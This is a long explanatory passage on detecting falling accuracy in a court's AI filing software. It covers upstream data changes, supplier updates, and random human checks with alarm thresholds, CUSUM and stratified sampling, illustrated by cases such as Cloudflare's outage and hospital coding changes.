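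The second was a bug that began on 26 March. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

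On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Such an instruction would count as an upstream change, like a new form or database, if a customer had written it, but the customer may not know about one written by the supplier.

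In both the 2025 and 2026 episodes, users noticed the decline before the supplier's tests detected it. This happened even though Anthropic has the model, the servers and a specialist evaluation team, so a court should not assume that its own supplier will be the first to spot a problem. But both accounts are by the company at fault. They also cannot show how often suppliers' tests fail, because suppliers whose tests catch a bad update before release have no incident to write about.

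### Repeating old questions

Complaints alone are weak evidence of performance drift. On 24 October 2026 an engineer who had just announced that he was leaving the Claude Code team publicly asked whether Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, had become "dumber". Tech Trenches reports that the post had more than 900,000 views by the next afternoon. An independent project, LiveNerf, tests Opus 5.5 on the same 78 hard questions every day, alongside a second model for comparison. It had found no change up to 23 October, but had no result yet for the period of the complaint.

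The court could do something similar by running the same 1,000 old filings, whose correct answers it has already settled, through the software every month. Because the inputs and labels stay fixed, a clear change in the score points to the model or the supplier's servers. Once the filings are labelled, this takes hardly any of the clerks' time.

Running the repeated test alongside the random check of new filings helps to locate a fault. If accuracy falls on both, the court should ask its supplier what has changed. If it falls only on the new filings, the more likely causes are a new rule, a new mix of cases or a change in how filings reach the software.

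The repeated test can't replace the random check, because it would show nothing after the new fee rule. It can also miss changes in the model unless the old filings go through the same service, with the same settings, as the live ones. LiveNerf fixes the model's reasoning setting, so it would not have detected Anthropic's March 2026 change to the default.

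## Upstream changes, when data reach the system in a different form

When the court reruns its 1,000 old filings, the software receives data that earlier steps prepared long ago. A new filing passes through a form, a scanner, a text-recognition program and a database before it reaches the model. Any of these can change while the mix of filings, the filing rules and the model stay the same.

### From paper form to model

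Suppose a tenant without a lawyer fills in the court's paper form for answering an eviction claim. She writes the case number in a box at the top right and the fee she has paid in a box below it. A clerk scans the form, and a text-recognition program turns the image into characters. Another program copies the characters from each box into a named field of the court's database. The model receives only those fields, not the paper form, and uses them to decide whether to accept the filing.

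| Step | Possible change | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A redesign moves the case number to the foot of the page | Whatever text now stands at the top right |
| Scanner | A new machine makes fainter images | Handwriting with characters missing |
| Text recognition | An update misreads some handwritten sevens as ones | A wrong case number |
| Field name | An engineer renames "fee_paid" as "amount_paid" | An empty fee field |
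| Unit | The payment system switches from dollars to cents | 4,000 instead of 40 |
| Missing value | A program starts to fill blanks with zero | A fee of zero where the true amount is unknown |

Software built on a language model usually has steps besides the model itself. A prompt template is the fixed set of instructions into which a program inserts each filing. If someone shortens it and drops the sentence about unsigned filings, the model may start to accept them. A document index is a searchable store of texts, such as the court's rules, from which a program fetches passages relevant to a filing. If an engineer rebuilds the index and leaves out a chapter, the model has to answer without it. The model may also use connected tools, such as a fee calculator, and may still write a fluent answer when a tool returns a blank. A court's own staff or contractors can make any of these changes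 in minutes, whereas changes to the model itself usually come from its supplier and count as performance drift.

### Why no error appears

A program reports an error when its data break a condition that a programmer wrote into it. An empty case number is still valid text and 4,000 is still a valid number, so the software keeps running and the model calculates an answer from them. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes changes of format and unit as common in industry, and says that such faults often go unnoticed in AI systems, unlike in ordinary software.

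Default values can make a fault even harder to notice. Some models cannot handle missing data, so programs commonly fill the gaps with default values. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on Amazon's data-checking software, warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. If the court's database fills a missing fee with zero, the model cannot distinguish a filer who paid nothing from one whose payment the system failed to record.

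A fault at Cloudflare was obvious in one version of its software but not in another. The company handles traffic for other companies' websites, and a model scores each request for signs that it comes from a bot, an automated program. At 11:05 on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that prepared the model's input file began returning duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, or input traits, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200.

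Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older software produced no errors but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers had restored most traffic by 14:30. Cloudflare does not report how many requests got a wrong score. If every customer had still been on the older software, no crash would have alerted the engineers to the fault.

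### Who makes the change

The permissions change was part of an effort to make the database more secure and reliable. It affected the bot model because whoever wrote an earlier query had assumed that only one set of tables would be visible. The owners of a database may have no list of the programs that read its fields. In a court, the people who redesign forms or buy scanners may work in a different office from those who run the AI software, and may have no reason to consider how their changes affect it.

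The problem is familiar to people who build AI systems. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the US, and East and West African countries in 2020 about work in fields such as health, credit and road safety. They call a data problem whose harmful effects build up in later steps a "data cascade". Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more.

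One medical-robotics project lost four months of data because the data lacked documentation and collaborators changed the data's layout without understanding the context. Practitioners discovered cascades caused by poor documentation through manual reviews, often by chance. The study attributes these problems partly to incentives, because building models leads to publications and promotion, while looking after data earns little recognition.

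The 92% is a share of people, not of AI systems. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on practitioners' own accounts. Their definition also covers problems that arose while a team was still building its model. The study is good evidence that data problems are widespread, but it does not show how often upstream changes damage systems already in use.

### One empty field

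One night an engineer updates the invented court's database. From then on, the case-number field comes out empty for 200 otherwise sound filings a month, 2% of the intake. The numbers are still on the forms, but the software treats these filings as having none and rejects them all. It still gets 98% of the other filings right:

0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 0% = 96%

Errors rise from 200 to 396 a month. The total is almost the same as in the earlier examples of more scanned filings and a new fee rule, but the errors start differently and share different features.

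| Example | Errors a month | How the fall begins | What the extra errors share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans rise to 30% of filings (data drift) | 400 | Usually over months | They are on scans, but for various reasons |
| A fee exemption ends (performance drift) | 392 | On a date the court knows | They are unpaid filings of one type |
| An update empties a field (upstream change) | 396 | Overnight, on a date the clerks may not know | They have the same empty field |

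If scans took ten months to rise from 10% to 30% of filings, accuracy would fall by 0.2 of a percentage point a month. The database update lowers it by the full two points before the next morning. The update is also easier to fix than a rise in scans, which would have no single repair. Once a clerk notices that several wrongly rejected filings have no case number in the database, an engineer can restore the field and search for every other filing with the same fault.

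Some upstream changes, however, are slow. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues about dust on lenses, unserviced equipment, and traffic cameras that the weather had moved. Cascades with physical causes like these took up to two or three years to emerge. Dirt building up on the glass of a court scanner would likewise cause a gradual decline in accuracy that looks like data drift.

A fault can also be intermittent. Cloudflare's software generated a new input file every five minutes while engineers were updating the database in stages. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database supplied it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

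To help locate a fault, the court could keep the original papers for some of its old test filings. If the software still processes the stored data correctly but makes errors when a clerk scans the same papers again, something between the scanner and the model has changed.

### A hospital's new records system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, replaced the records system in its intensive care unit, and each measurement got a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. A model that had learned to use code 211 would receive no heart rates for new patients, although staff were still recording them.

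Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used past records of 21,877 stays to test the effect. They trained four types of model to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether they would die in intensive care. They retrained each model every year on all earlier years and tested it on the next year. They did this first with the raw codes and then with 181 codes grouped by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that codes 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate.

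| Type of model | Largest fall in AUROC, raw codes | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted formula) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that allows for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both columns cover the same patients and years, so a change in the patients cannot explain the gap between them. Grouping the codes also raised the random forest's AUROC, from 0.82 to 0.86, when the researchers shuffled the years so that the model learned from both coding systems. But that gain is much smaller than the difference between a fall of 0.29 and one of 0.06.

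With the raw codes, most of the models did not recover quickly after 2008, even though they were retrained on new data each year. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

This was a test on old records, so no doctor relied on the failing predictions. The grouping also depended on experts who could compare the two coding systems in hindsight. At a hospital with a live model, someone would need to learn of the switch and add the new codes before the first patient arrived under the new system.

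### New scanners in breast screening

A new scanner can change the values a model receives without leaving any missing. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI for reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, on past images from 115,973 women in the UK. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner made by Hologic for further tests, but 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. Results were otherwise much the same across three manufacturers, so a screening service that recorded only the maker of each scanner would have missed the difference.

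The gap is 46 extra recalls per 1,000 women. Some of these recalls may have been warranted. The women were also not assigned to scanners at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In 2023 the researchers ran the AI at 12 sites in London without letting its results affect anyone's care. They had set its cut-off for recall using images from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the researchers made the cut-off stricter without changing the model. Its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

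Kelly and colleagues attribute the high initial rates to differences between the 2016 and 2023 data, which also affected the human readers' results. Newer scanners may have been one of several causes. The team noticed the problem from the recall rate, without waiting for diagnoses, but it had planned to review that rate and had human readers' rates for comparison.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) used 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme to compare a commercial AI system's performance on three scanners. It also found considerable variation, and tested separate cut-offs for each scanner. The mammograms included only 130 cancers across the three scanners, so any estimate of how many cancers the AI misses on one scanner is rough. Still, both studies suggest that an organisation should retest its cut-off when it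 buys a new scanner, even from the same manufacturer.

### Checks on the data and what they miss

Many upstream changes are easier to catch in the data than in the model's answers. In the Google paper *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that errors in the input can cancel out any benefit from a better algorithm. They wanted organisations to treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm.

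A schema is a written description of the data a system expects, including each field's name, the type of value it holds and whether it may be empty. A schema check compares incoming data with that description. It would catch the renamed fee field immediately, and would have caught the Boston hospital's new codes. A range check tests whether a value lies within set limits. If no filing fee exceeds 500 dollars, a fee of 4,000 dollars fails the check.

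Data-checking software can do much of this automatically. According to its documentation, Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can draft a schema from existing data, compare live data with training data, and look for changes over time. Drafting the schema automatically saves work, but the schema may treat faults already in the data as normal. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives an alert that the number of columns has changed, traces the change to another team's software, and reverts that software's latest update, which may be the quickest repair.

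A schema check catches the court's empty case numbers only if the schema requires a case number. Suppose 1,000 filings a month open new cases and rightly have no case number yet. The schema then has to allow an empty field, so all 200 damaged filings pass. A check on the monthly count of empty fields would show a rise from 1,000 to 1,200, far too large to be chance.

Someone also has to decide how much bad data to tolerate. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), who built a data-checking system at Meta, found that batches of data for retraining almost always contained some corrupted values. If the system blocks too many batches, the company keeps using outdated models, but if the system blocks too few, the company deploys broken ones. A court has an easier choice because it can send a single suspect filing to a clerk and let the software process the rest.

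Other defences work before a change happens. One is a data contract, an agreement between the team that produces data and the teams that use them. It sets out each field's meaning, unit and permitted values, and how much notice the producer must give of a change. With notice, the court can run test filings through the new scanner or database before it goes live. But a contract binds only the people who signed it. After its outage, Cloudflare decided to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users.

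These checks are weakest when a value is valid but has a different meaning. A range check easily catches a switch from kilograms to grams, which multiplies every value by 1,000. A switch from dollars to euros, an example given by Holdsworth and colleagues, is harder to catch because it changes the true value of each amount much less, and an ordinary fee in one currency looks like an ordinary fee in the other.

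Suppose the court's "date received" field has always held the day a paper filing reached the counter, but after an update it holds the day a clerk scanned the filing. Every entry is still a real, recent date, so it passes the schema and range checks. But if a filing arrives on Friday, the last permitted day, and a clerk scans it on Monday, it now appears late. If this happens to 100 valid filings a month, the software will wrongly reject all of them, and accuracy will fall by about one percentage point.

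Random checks need to start from the original filing, because a clerk who looks only at the database record will see Monday's date and agree with the software. The clerk will find the error in one of these filings by checking it against the date stamp on the paper.

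## The case for random human checks that never stop

The main argument for random checks is that they measure accuracy whatever has lowered it, including causes that nobody foresaw. If an update changes the meaning of a database field and the software gives a wrong answer, a clerk who compares the filing with the date stamp on the paper can work out the right answer and record the error without knowing about the update. She would do the same if a new fee rule or a supplier's update had caused the error.

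### Why the cause does not matter

If every filing has the same chance of selection, the share of errors in the sample is, on average, the share of errors in the month's intake. With E errors among N filings, a sample of n filings should contain:

n × E / N errors

After the database update that emptied the case-number field for some filings, the software made 396 errors in 10,000 filings, about half of them because of the update. At that rate, 200 random checks should find about eight errors. That estimate doesn't depend on why the software went wrong. A schema check catches only the kinds of fault its author anticipated. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some shifts in the data lower accuracy and others don't, so a harmless change may set off an alarm on the inputs.

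Collecting complaints instead would cost the court almost nothing, but complaints, like filers' ratings, would rarely reveal a defective filing that the software had wrongly accepted.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social network Pinterest randomly samples posts every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Across several types of rule, the estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, though the paper gives no figure for the correlation. People under-report many harms, and some users don't report content that they went looking for. The paper is about the spread of bad content, not the accuracy of an AI system, but a court that relied on complaints would have similar gaps.

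Random checks need to continue indefinitely because a sample measures accuracy only for the filings the court drew it from, and cannot detect a fault that starts later. If the court stopped checking after two good years and accuracy then fell to 96%, the software would make 200 extra errors a month until somebody happened to notice.

### Drawing and checking the sample

The court first needs a complete list of the filings the software has decided, including rejections, acceptances, filings that arrived overnight, and any the software processed in an unusual way. A filing missing from the list can't be selected, so its errors can't appear in the estimate. Pinterest's system makes some posts more likely to be selected than others, based partly on a risk score, but every post has some chance. If a new post has no score yet, the system uses a stand-in value, such as the day's median, to keep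 the post in the pool.

A program should make the draw, because a clerk who picks by hand may avoid long or difficult filings. It should draw one in fifty of each day's filings, about ten per working day, rather than all 200 on the last day of the month. By checking filings daily, the clerks find serious faults sooner and get a record of when the errors began.

The clerk should decide whether to accept the filing before seeing the software's answer, since people who see an answer first may simply agree with it. The date-stamp example shows why she should work from the original document. If the two answers differ, a second clerk can settle the matter without knowing which one is the software's.

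For each check, the clerk or the software should record:

- the type of case and the type of filing
- the dates on which the filing arrived and the software decided it
- the source of the data, including the scanner, the version of the form and any empty fields
- the version of the AI software
- the chance that the filing had of being selected.

These details let the court analyse the errors later in ways it didn't plan for. Dobi and colleagues store a breakdown of where people saw each sampled post, so staff can compare countries or parts of the site without drawing a new sample. They call this the critical engineering step. NCSC advises courts to require vendors to provide audit logs, which could supply some of the same details.

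If a check takes five minutes, 200 checks a month take about 17 hours of clerks' time, and 500 take about 42. Pinterest saves most of this labour by having a language model label its samples. It reports that labelling became about 15 times faster and less than a tenth as expensive. Before relying on the model for any rule, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority of three human labels, and it continues to monitor the model's decisions. The labelling model can change too, so Pinterest still needs people to check it.

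### What the number of errors proves

A month with no errors in the sample does not show that the software makes none. Suppose its true error rate is p. The chance that n random checks all find a right answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper limit. For 200 clean checks, the limit is 1.5%, which would still allow 150 errors in the month. The court would need about 3,000 clean checks to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

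If the clerks find four errors in a month's 200 checks, their best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With only one month's checks, they can't distinguish 98% accuracy from 96%. If they find 48 errors in a year's 2,400 checks, the range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.6%. But this is an average for the year, and a fault that began in November would hardly affect it.

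Precision depends mainly on the number of checks, not the number of filings. Palm Beach County automates five times as many filings as the invented court receives, but 200 checks would give it almost the same precision.

A stored test measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on statistics for AI evaluation, distinguishes this from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions, which needs a wider margin of error because a different choice of questions would have given a different score. If the software gets all 1,000 of the court's old test filings right, it has scored 100% on that set, but its error rate on similar filings could still be 0.3%, even if the court originally drew the set at random.

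### Setting the alarm

The court should decide what will trigger an alarm before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who hopes all is well can explain away nine errors this month and ten the next. An alarm can sound when accuracy has not changed (a false alarm) or fail to sound when accuracy has fallen.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each number of errors. If the error rate is p, the chance that n checks find at least c errors is:

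P(X ≥ c) = the sum, from k = c to n, of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 200 checks a month, an alarm set to sound at nine or more errors gives a false alarm in about 2% of months when accuracy is 98%. If accuracy falls to 96%, the alarm sounds in 41% of months. With 500 checks a month and an alarm at 17 or more errors, the chance of detecting that fall in a given month rises to 78%.

| Checks a month | Alarm at | 98% accurate (false alarm) | 97% accurate | 96% accurate | 95% accurate |
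|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 errors | 2.0% | 15% | 41% | 67% |
| 500 | 17 errors | 2.6% | 33% | 78% | 97% |

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more real drops in accuracy but causes more false alarms. If the court with 200 checks lowered its threshold to eight errors, it would catch a fall to 96% in 55% of months, but false alarms would rise to about 5% of months. At ten errors, false alarms would drop below 1% of months, but the court would catch the fall in only 28%. There is no standard threshold. Rao and colleagues list the best timing of monitoring among the field's open questions.

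A false-alarm rate of 2% a month gives a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The average time between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length, is about 50 months, or 10,000 checks. Ackerman and colleagues warn that designers of alarms often ignore how this risk builds up. In a simulation, they applied a test with a 5% false-alarm rate 81 times to a growing sample in which nothing had changed. At least one false alarm occurred in 23% of runs. With separate samples for the 81 tests, it would have been 98%.

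The court can avoid one version of this problem because the count of errors never goes down within a month. Raising the alarm at the ninth error, instead of at the end of the month, produces no extra false alarms and speeds up the response to a severe fault. If accuracy dropped to 80%, the clerks would reach nine errors after about 45 checks, or within a week of work.

### How long a fall goes unnoticed

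The detection delay is the time between the start of a fall in accuracy and the alarm. If the alarm has a chance d of sounding in each month after the fall, the chance that it first sounds in month m is (1 − d)ᵐ⁻¹ × d, and the average delay is 1/d months. For a fall to 96% with 200 checks, d is 0.41, so the average delay is about 2.5 months. In about one case in five, the alarm will not have sounded after three months.

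| True accuracy after the fall | Average delay, 200 checks | Extra errors before the alarm | Average delay, 500 checks | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6.7 months | about 670 | 3.0 months | about 300 |
| 96% | 2.5 months | about 490 | 1.3 months | about 260 |
| 95% | 1.5 months | about 450 | 1.0 month | about 310 |

The table assumes a sudden fall on the first day of a month and counts every month in full. The extra errors are those beyond the usual 200 a month. A small fall causes fewer errors each month but takes longer to trigger the alarm, so it can cause more extra errors in total. With 200 checks, a fall to 97% causes about 670 extra errors, against about 450 for a fall to 95%. Moving from 200 checks to 500 takes 25 more hours a month and roughly halves the extra errors from a fall to 96%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such falls occur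 and how much an error harms the person who filed.

These delays assume that the clerks finish each check promptly, so an organisation that has to wait for an outcome must add the waiting time. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), most labels for card fraud arrive within days, while those for insurance claims take months to years and those for some clinical outcomes take years. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

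*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how such waits affect an alarm for a classifier that handles 300 cases a day. The alarm was set to sound when the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell by more than 5%. It sounded shortly after the decline began when labels were immediate, several steps later when they were a week late, and never when they were a month late. But the simulation covered only about 33 days, which left almost no time for the month-late labels to arrive, so it shows that late labels delay the alarm but doesn't establish that they prevent it.

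For a court, this favours a clerk's judgment over a later outcome such as a successful appeal, because the clerk can label a filing on the day it arrives.

### Keeping a running total

The monthly alarm ignores everything that happened in earlier months. If the clerks find seven errors, then eight, then seven, the alarm stays silent each time, although three such months in a row would be unusual for software that normally produces four. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. Its formula is:

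Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is the running total after month t, xₜ is the number of errors found that month, and k is an allowance subtracted each month. The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen limit, h. The court expects four errors a month at 98% accuracy and eight at 96%, so it can set k at 6, halfway between. Suppose it sets h at 4.

| Month | Errors found | Calculation | Running total |
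|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 6, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 + 8 − 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 + 7 − 6 | 4 (alarm) |

Because the total can't fall below zero, a long good record doesn't delay the alarm when the software develops a new fault. Without this rule, two years of four errors a month would push the total down to −48, and the court's alarm would sound only after many bad months.

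To compare the two kinds of alarm, one can calculate how the total moves from month to month, using the same binomial chances.

| Alarm rule, 200 checks a month | Average time between false alarms | Average delay at 97% accuracy | Average delay at 96% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine errors in one month | 50 months | 6.7 months | 2.5 months |
| Running total of 3 | 40 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
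| Running total of 4 | 86 months | 7.1 months | 2.6 months |

With the higher limit, the court gets far fewer false alarms but slightly longer delays. It detects falls in accuracy sooner with the lower limit, but has false alarms somewhat more often. Neither limit shortens the delay as much as moving to 500 checks. But keeping a running total takes none of the clerks' time, so a court that cannot do more checks has little reason not to keep one.

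Newer methods follow the same principle. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of social-media posts, uses a test that collects evidence batch by batch until there is enough to conclude, at a chosen significance level, that the error rate has risen above a set multiple of its starting level.

### Checking some kinds of filing more often

In a plain random sample of 200, the court checks only about 20 scans. It could instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the filings into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The court can then check more of the filings it knows least about, but it has to weight the results.

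Suppose the clerks check 50 of the month's 1,000 scans and find six errors, then check 150 of the 9,000 other filings and find two. Eight errors in 200 checks looks like an error rate of 4%, but scans make up a quarter of the sample and only a tenth of the intake. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the intake:

0.10 × 6/50 + 0.90 × 2/150 = 1.2% + 1.2% = 2.4%

We can get the same answer by counting each error as many times as the number of filings its check represents. Scans had a one-in-20 chance of selection, so each error on a scan counts as 20. Other filings had a one-in-60 chance, so each error on those counts as 60. With six errors on scans and two on other filings, the estimate is 6 × 20 + 2 × 60 = 240 errors among 10,000 filings. Pinterest's method also divides by the chance of selection, even when that chance differs for every post. The court must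 also base its alarm on the weighted estimate, because the old limit of nine errors assumed a plain random sample.

The court has to weight each group by its share in the current month. If scans had risen to 30% and the court still gave them a weight of 0.10, it would underestimate its errors, just as the hospital with a fixed quota of male and female patients underestimated its false alerts.

There are two common ways to divide the checks. Proportional allocation follows each group's share of the intake, which here means 20 scans and 180 others. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more checks to groups that are large or have variable results. The number of checks for a group is proportional to:

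W × √(p(1 − p))

W is the group's share of the intake and p is its error rate. If the error rate is 11% for scans and 1% for the rest, the formula assigns 52 checks to scans and 148 to the rest. Together, these 200 checks give an estimate about as precise as 270 plain random checks would.

But the formula requires the error rates that the checks are meant to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for this reason and use proportional allocation in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. A court with years of past checks can use old error rates as a guide. If those rates are out of date, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but it may be less precise than the court expected.

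Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon combine strata with importance sampling, which picks more of the cases that are likely errors according to the model's own scores. They tested the combination on six labelled datasets by revealing only a limited number of labels at a time. For a model that read handwritten digits with about 1% errors, 100 labels gave roughly the precision of 900 plain random ones. For a credit model with 19% errors, the gain was only about 1.4 times. On a breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than plain random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly.

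A court should treat the largest gain with caution. After the new fee rule, its software would still assign high confidence to the unpaid filings it wrongly accepted. A sample that favoured uncertain filings would contain few of these errors, and each would carry a large weight, so the estimate would vary widely from month to month. The safer choice is to favour groups that clerks know to be difficult, such as scans, and to draw at random within each group.

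### Reading the errors

Data drift, performance drift and upstream changes tend to produce different patterns in the errors that clerks find. The table below shows an example of each in the court's plain random sample of 200. In the performance-drift example, a supplier's update lowers accuracy by two percentage points on both scans and other filings. In the upstream example, the empty case-number field affects 2% of scans and 2% of other filings.

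| Source of the fall | Scans in the sample | Expected errors on scans | Expected errors on other filings | What the clerks would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 20 | 2.2 | 1.8 | The usual mixture |
| Data drift: scans rise to 30% of filings | 60 | 6.6 | 1.4 | Errors cluster in a growing case type, whose own error rate has not changed |
| Performance drift: an update makes the model worse | 20 | 2.6 | 5.4 | Errors are spread over familiar cases and have various causes |
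| Upstream change: an update empties a field | 20 | 2.6 | 5.4 | Errors appear suddenly, and about four share an empty field |

The last two rows have the same expected errors in each group, so a court that recorded only the type of filing could not tell them apart. The clerks therefore also need to record the data source and any empty fields.

The patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. Eight errors are too few for a reliable breakdown, and two changes can happen at once. Performance drift can also produce a cluster of errors that looks much like an upstream change, as when the fee exemption ended and errors suddenly appeared on a single familiar type of filing. A clerk could tell the two causes apart by comparing the database with the original papers. If the fee rule was the cause, the database would match the papers and the software would be applying an old rule. If the empty field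 was the cause, the number would be on the paper but missing from the database.

Once the clerks suspect a cause, targeted review becomes useful. They can pull 50 filings with an empty case number and 50 with the number filled in, and they will soon know whether the empty field is causing the errors.

### After the alarm

An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. A participant in one of the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report described the plan for a detected anomaly as "unclear". The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies*, written for UK police forces, recommends that a force appoint a product manager to watch for drift and set thresholds in advance that trigger a response. The court could do the same, and give the manager the authority to suspend the software.

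A second clerk should recheck the nine filings to confirm the errors, since a mistaken label can cause a false alarm. When Pinterest's alarm goes off, staff first have the same posts labelled again and send the posts that most influence the estimate to experts.

**After an alarm, the court should draw more checks.** It has a false alarm about once every 50 months. If real falls were equally rare, about half of all alarms would be false. If the court took 17 or more errors in a fresh random sample of 500 filings as confirmation, it would confirm a real fall to 96% about 78% of the time and wrongly confirm a false alarm less than 3% of the time. It should judge the new sample on its own, because it is following up on the first sample only for its high count. If the new count falls just short of 17, more checks are better than an all-clear.

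To protect new filings during the investigation, people can review every filing of the affected kind before the software's decision takes effect. If the errors have no pattern, reviewers may need to check all filings. At five minutes each, 10,000 filings a month would take more than 800 hours to review, the work of about five full-time clerks, so few courts could keep this up for long.

If an update to the model, a form or a database caused the problem, the quickest repair is usually to return to the previous version, provided the court or its supplier has kept it. NCSC advises courts to reserve the right to refuse updates that nobody has properly vetted, which gives them some control before a change. Data drift has no previous version to restore, but the court can send scans to clerks until the supplier has improved the software.

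**Past decisions need re-examining**, because repairing the software does not help people whose filings it has already mishandled. A tenant whose answer the software wrongly rejected may have lost the eviction case by default. The dates in the clerks' records and the update logs help the court estimate when accuracy began to fall. If the errors all involve the same empty field, an engineer can search for every filing with that field empty, or about 490 filings after a delay of 2.5 months. If the errors have nothing in common, the court may have to review all of the roughly 25,000 filings from that period, or start with the rejections, where a mistake is likely to do the most harm.

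After the repair, the court should draw another sample to confirm that accuracy has recovered and restart its running total from zero. How long it keeps the extra checks depends on its rules for cutting and restoring them.

### Rare faults

The main objection to random checks is that a small sample misses rare faults. Suppose a fault makes the software wrong on 1% of filings, or 100 a month. Each filing has a 98% chance of not being sampled, so the chance of missing all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the fault affects 0.1% of filings, or ten a month, the chance of missing all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

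Even these figures overstate how well the sample detects faults, because finding one affected filing may not be enough to trigger the alarm. The 1% fault would increase the expected number of errors from four to about six, and the alarm would sound in only about 15% of months. The 0.1% fault would increase it from four to 4.2, which no practical alarm could detect. The clerks would need to check about 2,600 filings a month, a quarter of the intake, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten affected filings.

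Defenders of random checks can reply that clerks may find the cause of any error they sample, even if the alarm hasn't sounded. If a clerk sees that a case number is on the paper but missing from the database, an engineer can use that one filing to search for all the others with the same fault. A fault that affects ten filings a month affects 120 in a year, and a court that keeps checking all year has a 91% chance of sampling at least one of them.

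This reply works for faults that leave a visible trace, but a year is a long time to wait if each error is serious. A court may receive only 50 emergency petitions a month for protection from a violent partner, and a plain random sample would include about one of them. The court can put these petitions in a separate stratum and check all 50, which takes about four hours a month, while it continues to sample the rest of its filings. This solves the problem for the kinds of filing that the court already knows are important.

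Faulty labels limit what any sample can reveal about very rare errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the posts it flags will be acceptable. A larger sample would not solve this, because the wrong flags would increase in proportion to the correct ones.

The objection holds for a rare fault that affects an ordinary type of filing and leaves no obvious trace. A complaint or a check on the data may well reveal such a fault before the random sample does, so the court needs those as well. But the court can't tell from complaints or data checks how many errors they miss. The random sample lets it estimate that number, though the margin of error is too wide to reveal ten bad decisions a month.

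## The case for automatic monitoring in place of human checks

People who favour automatic monitoring can point out that a sample of 200 filings will probably miss the ten bad ones each month. Software can examine all 10,000, each on the day it arrives. After setup, it can examine an extra filing at almost no cost, while a clerk needs about five minutes.

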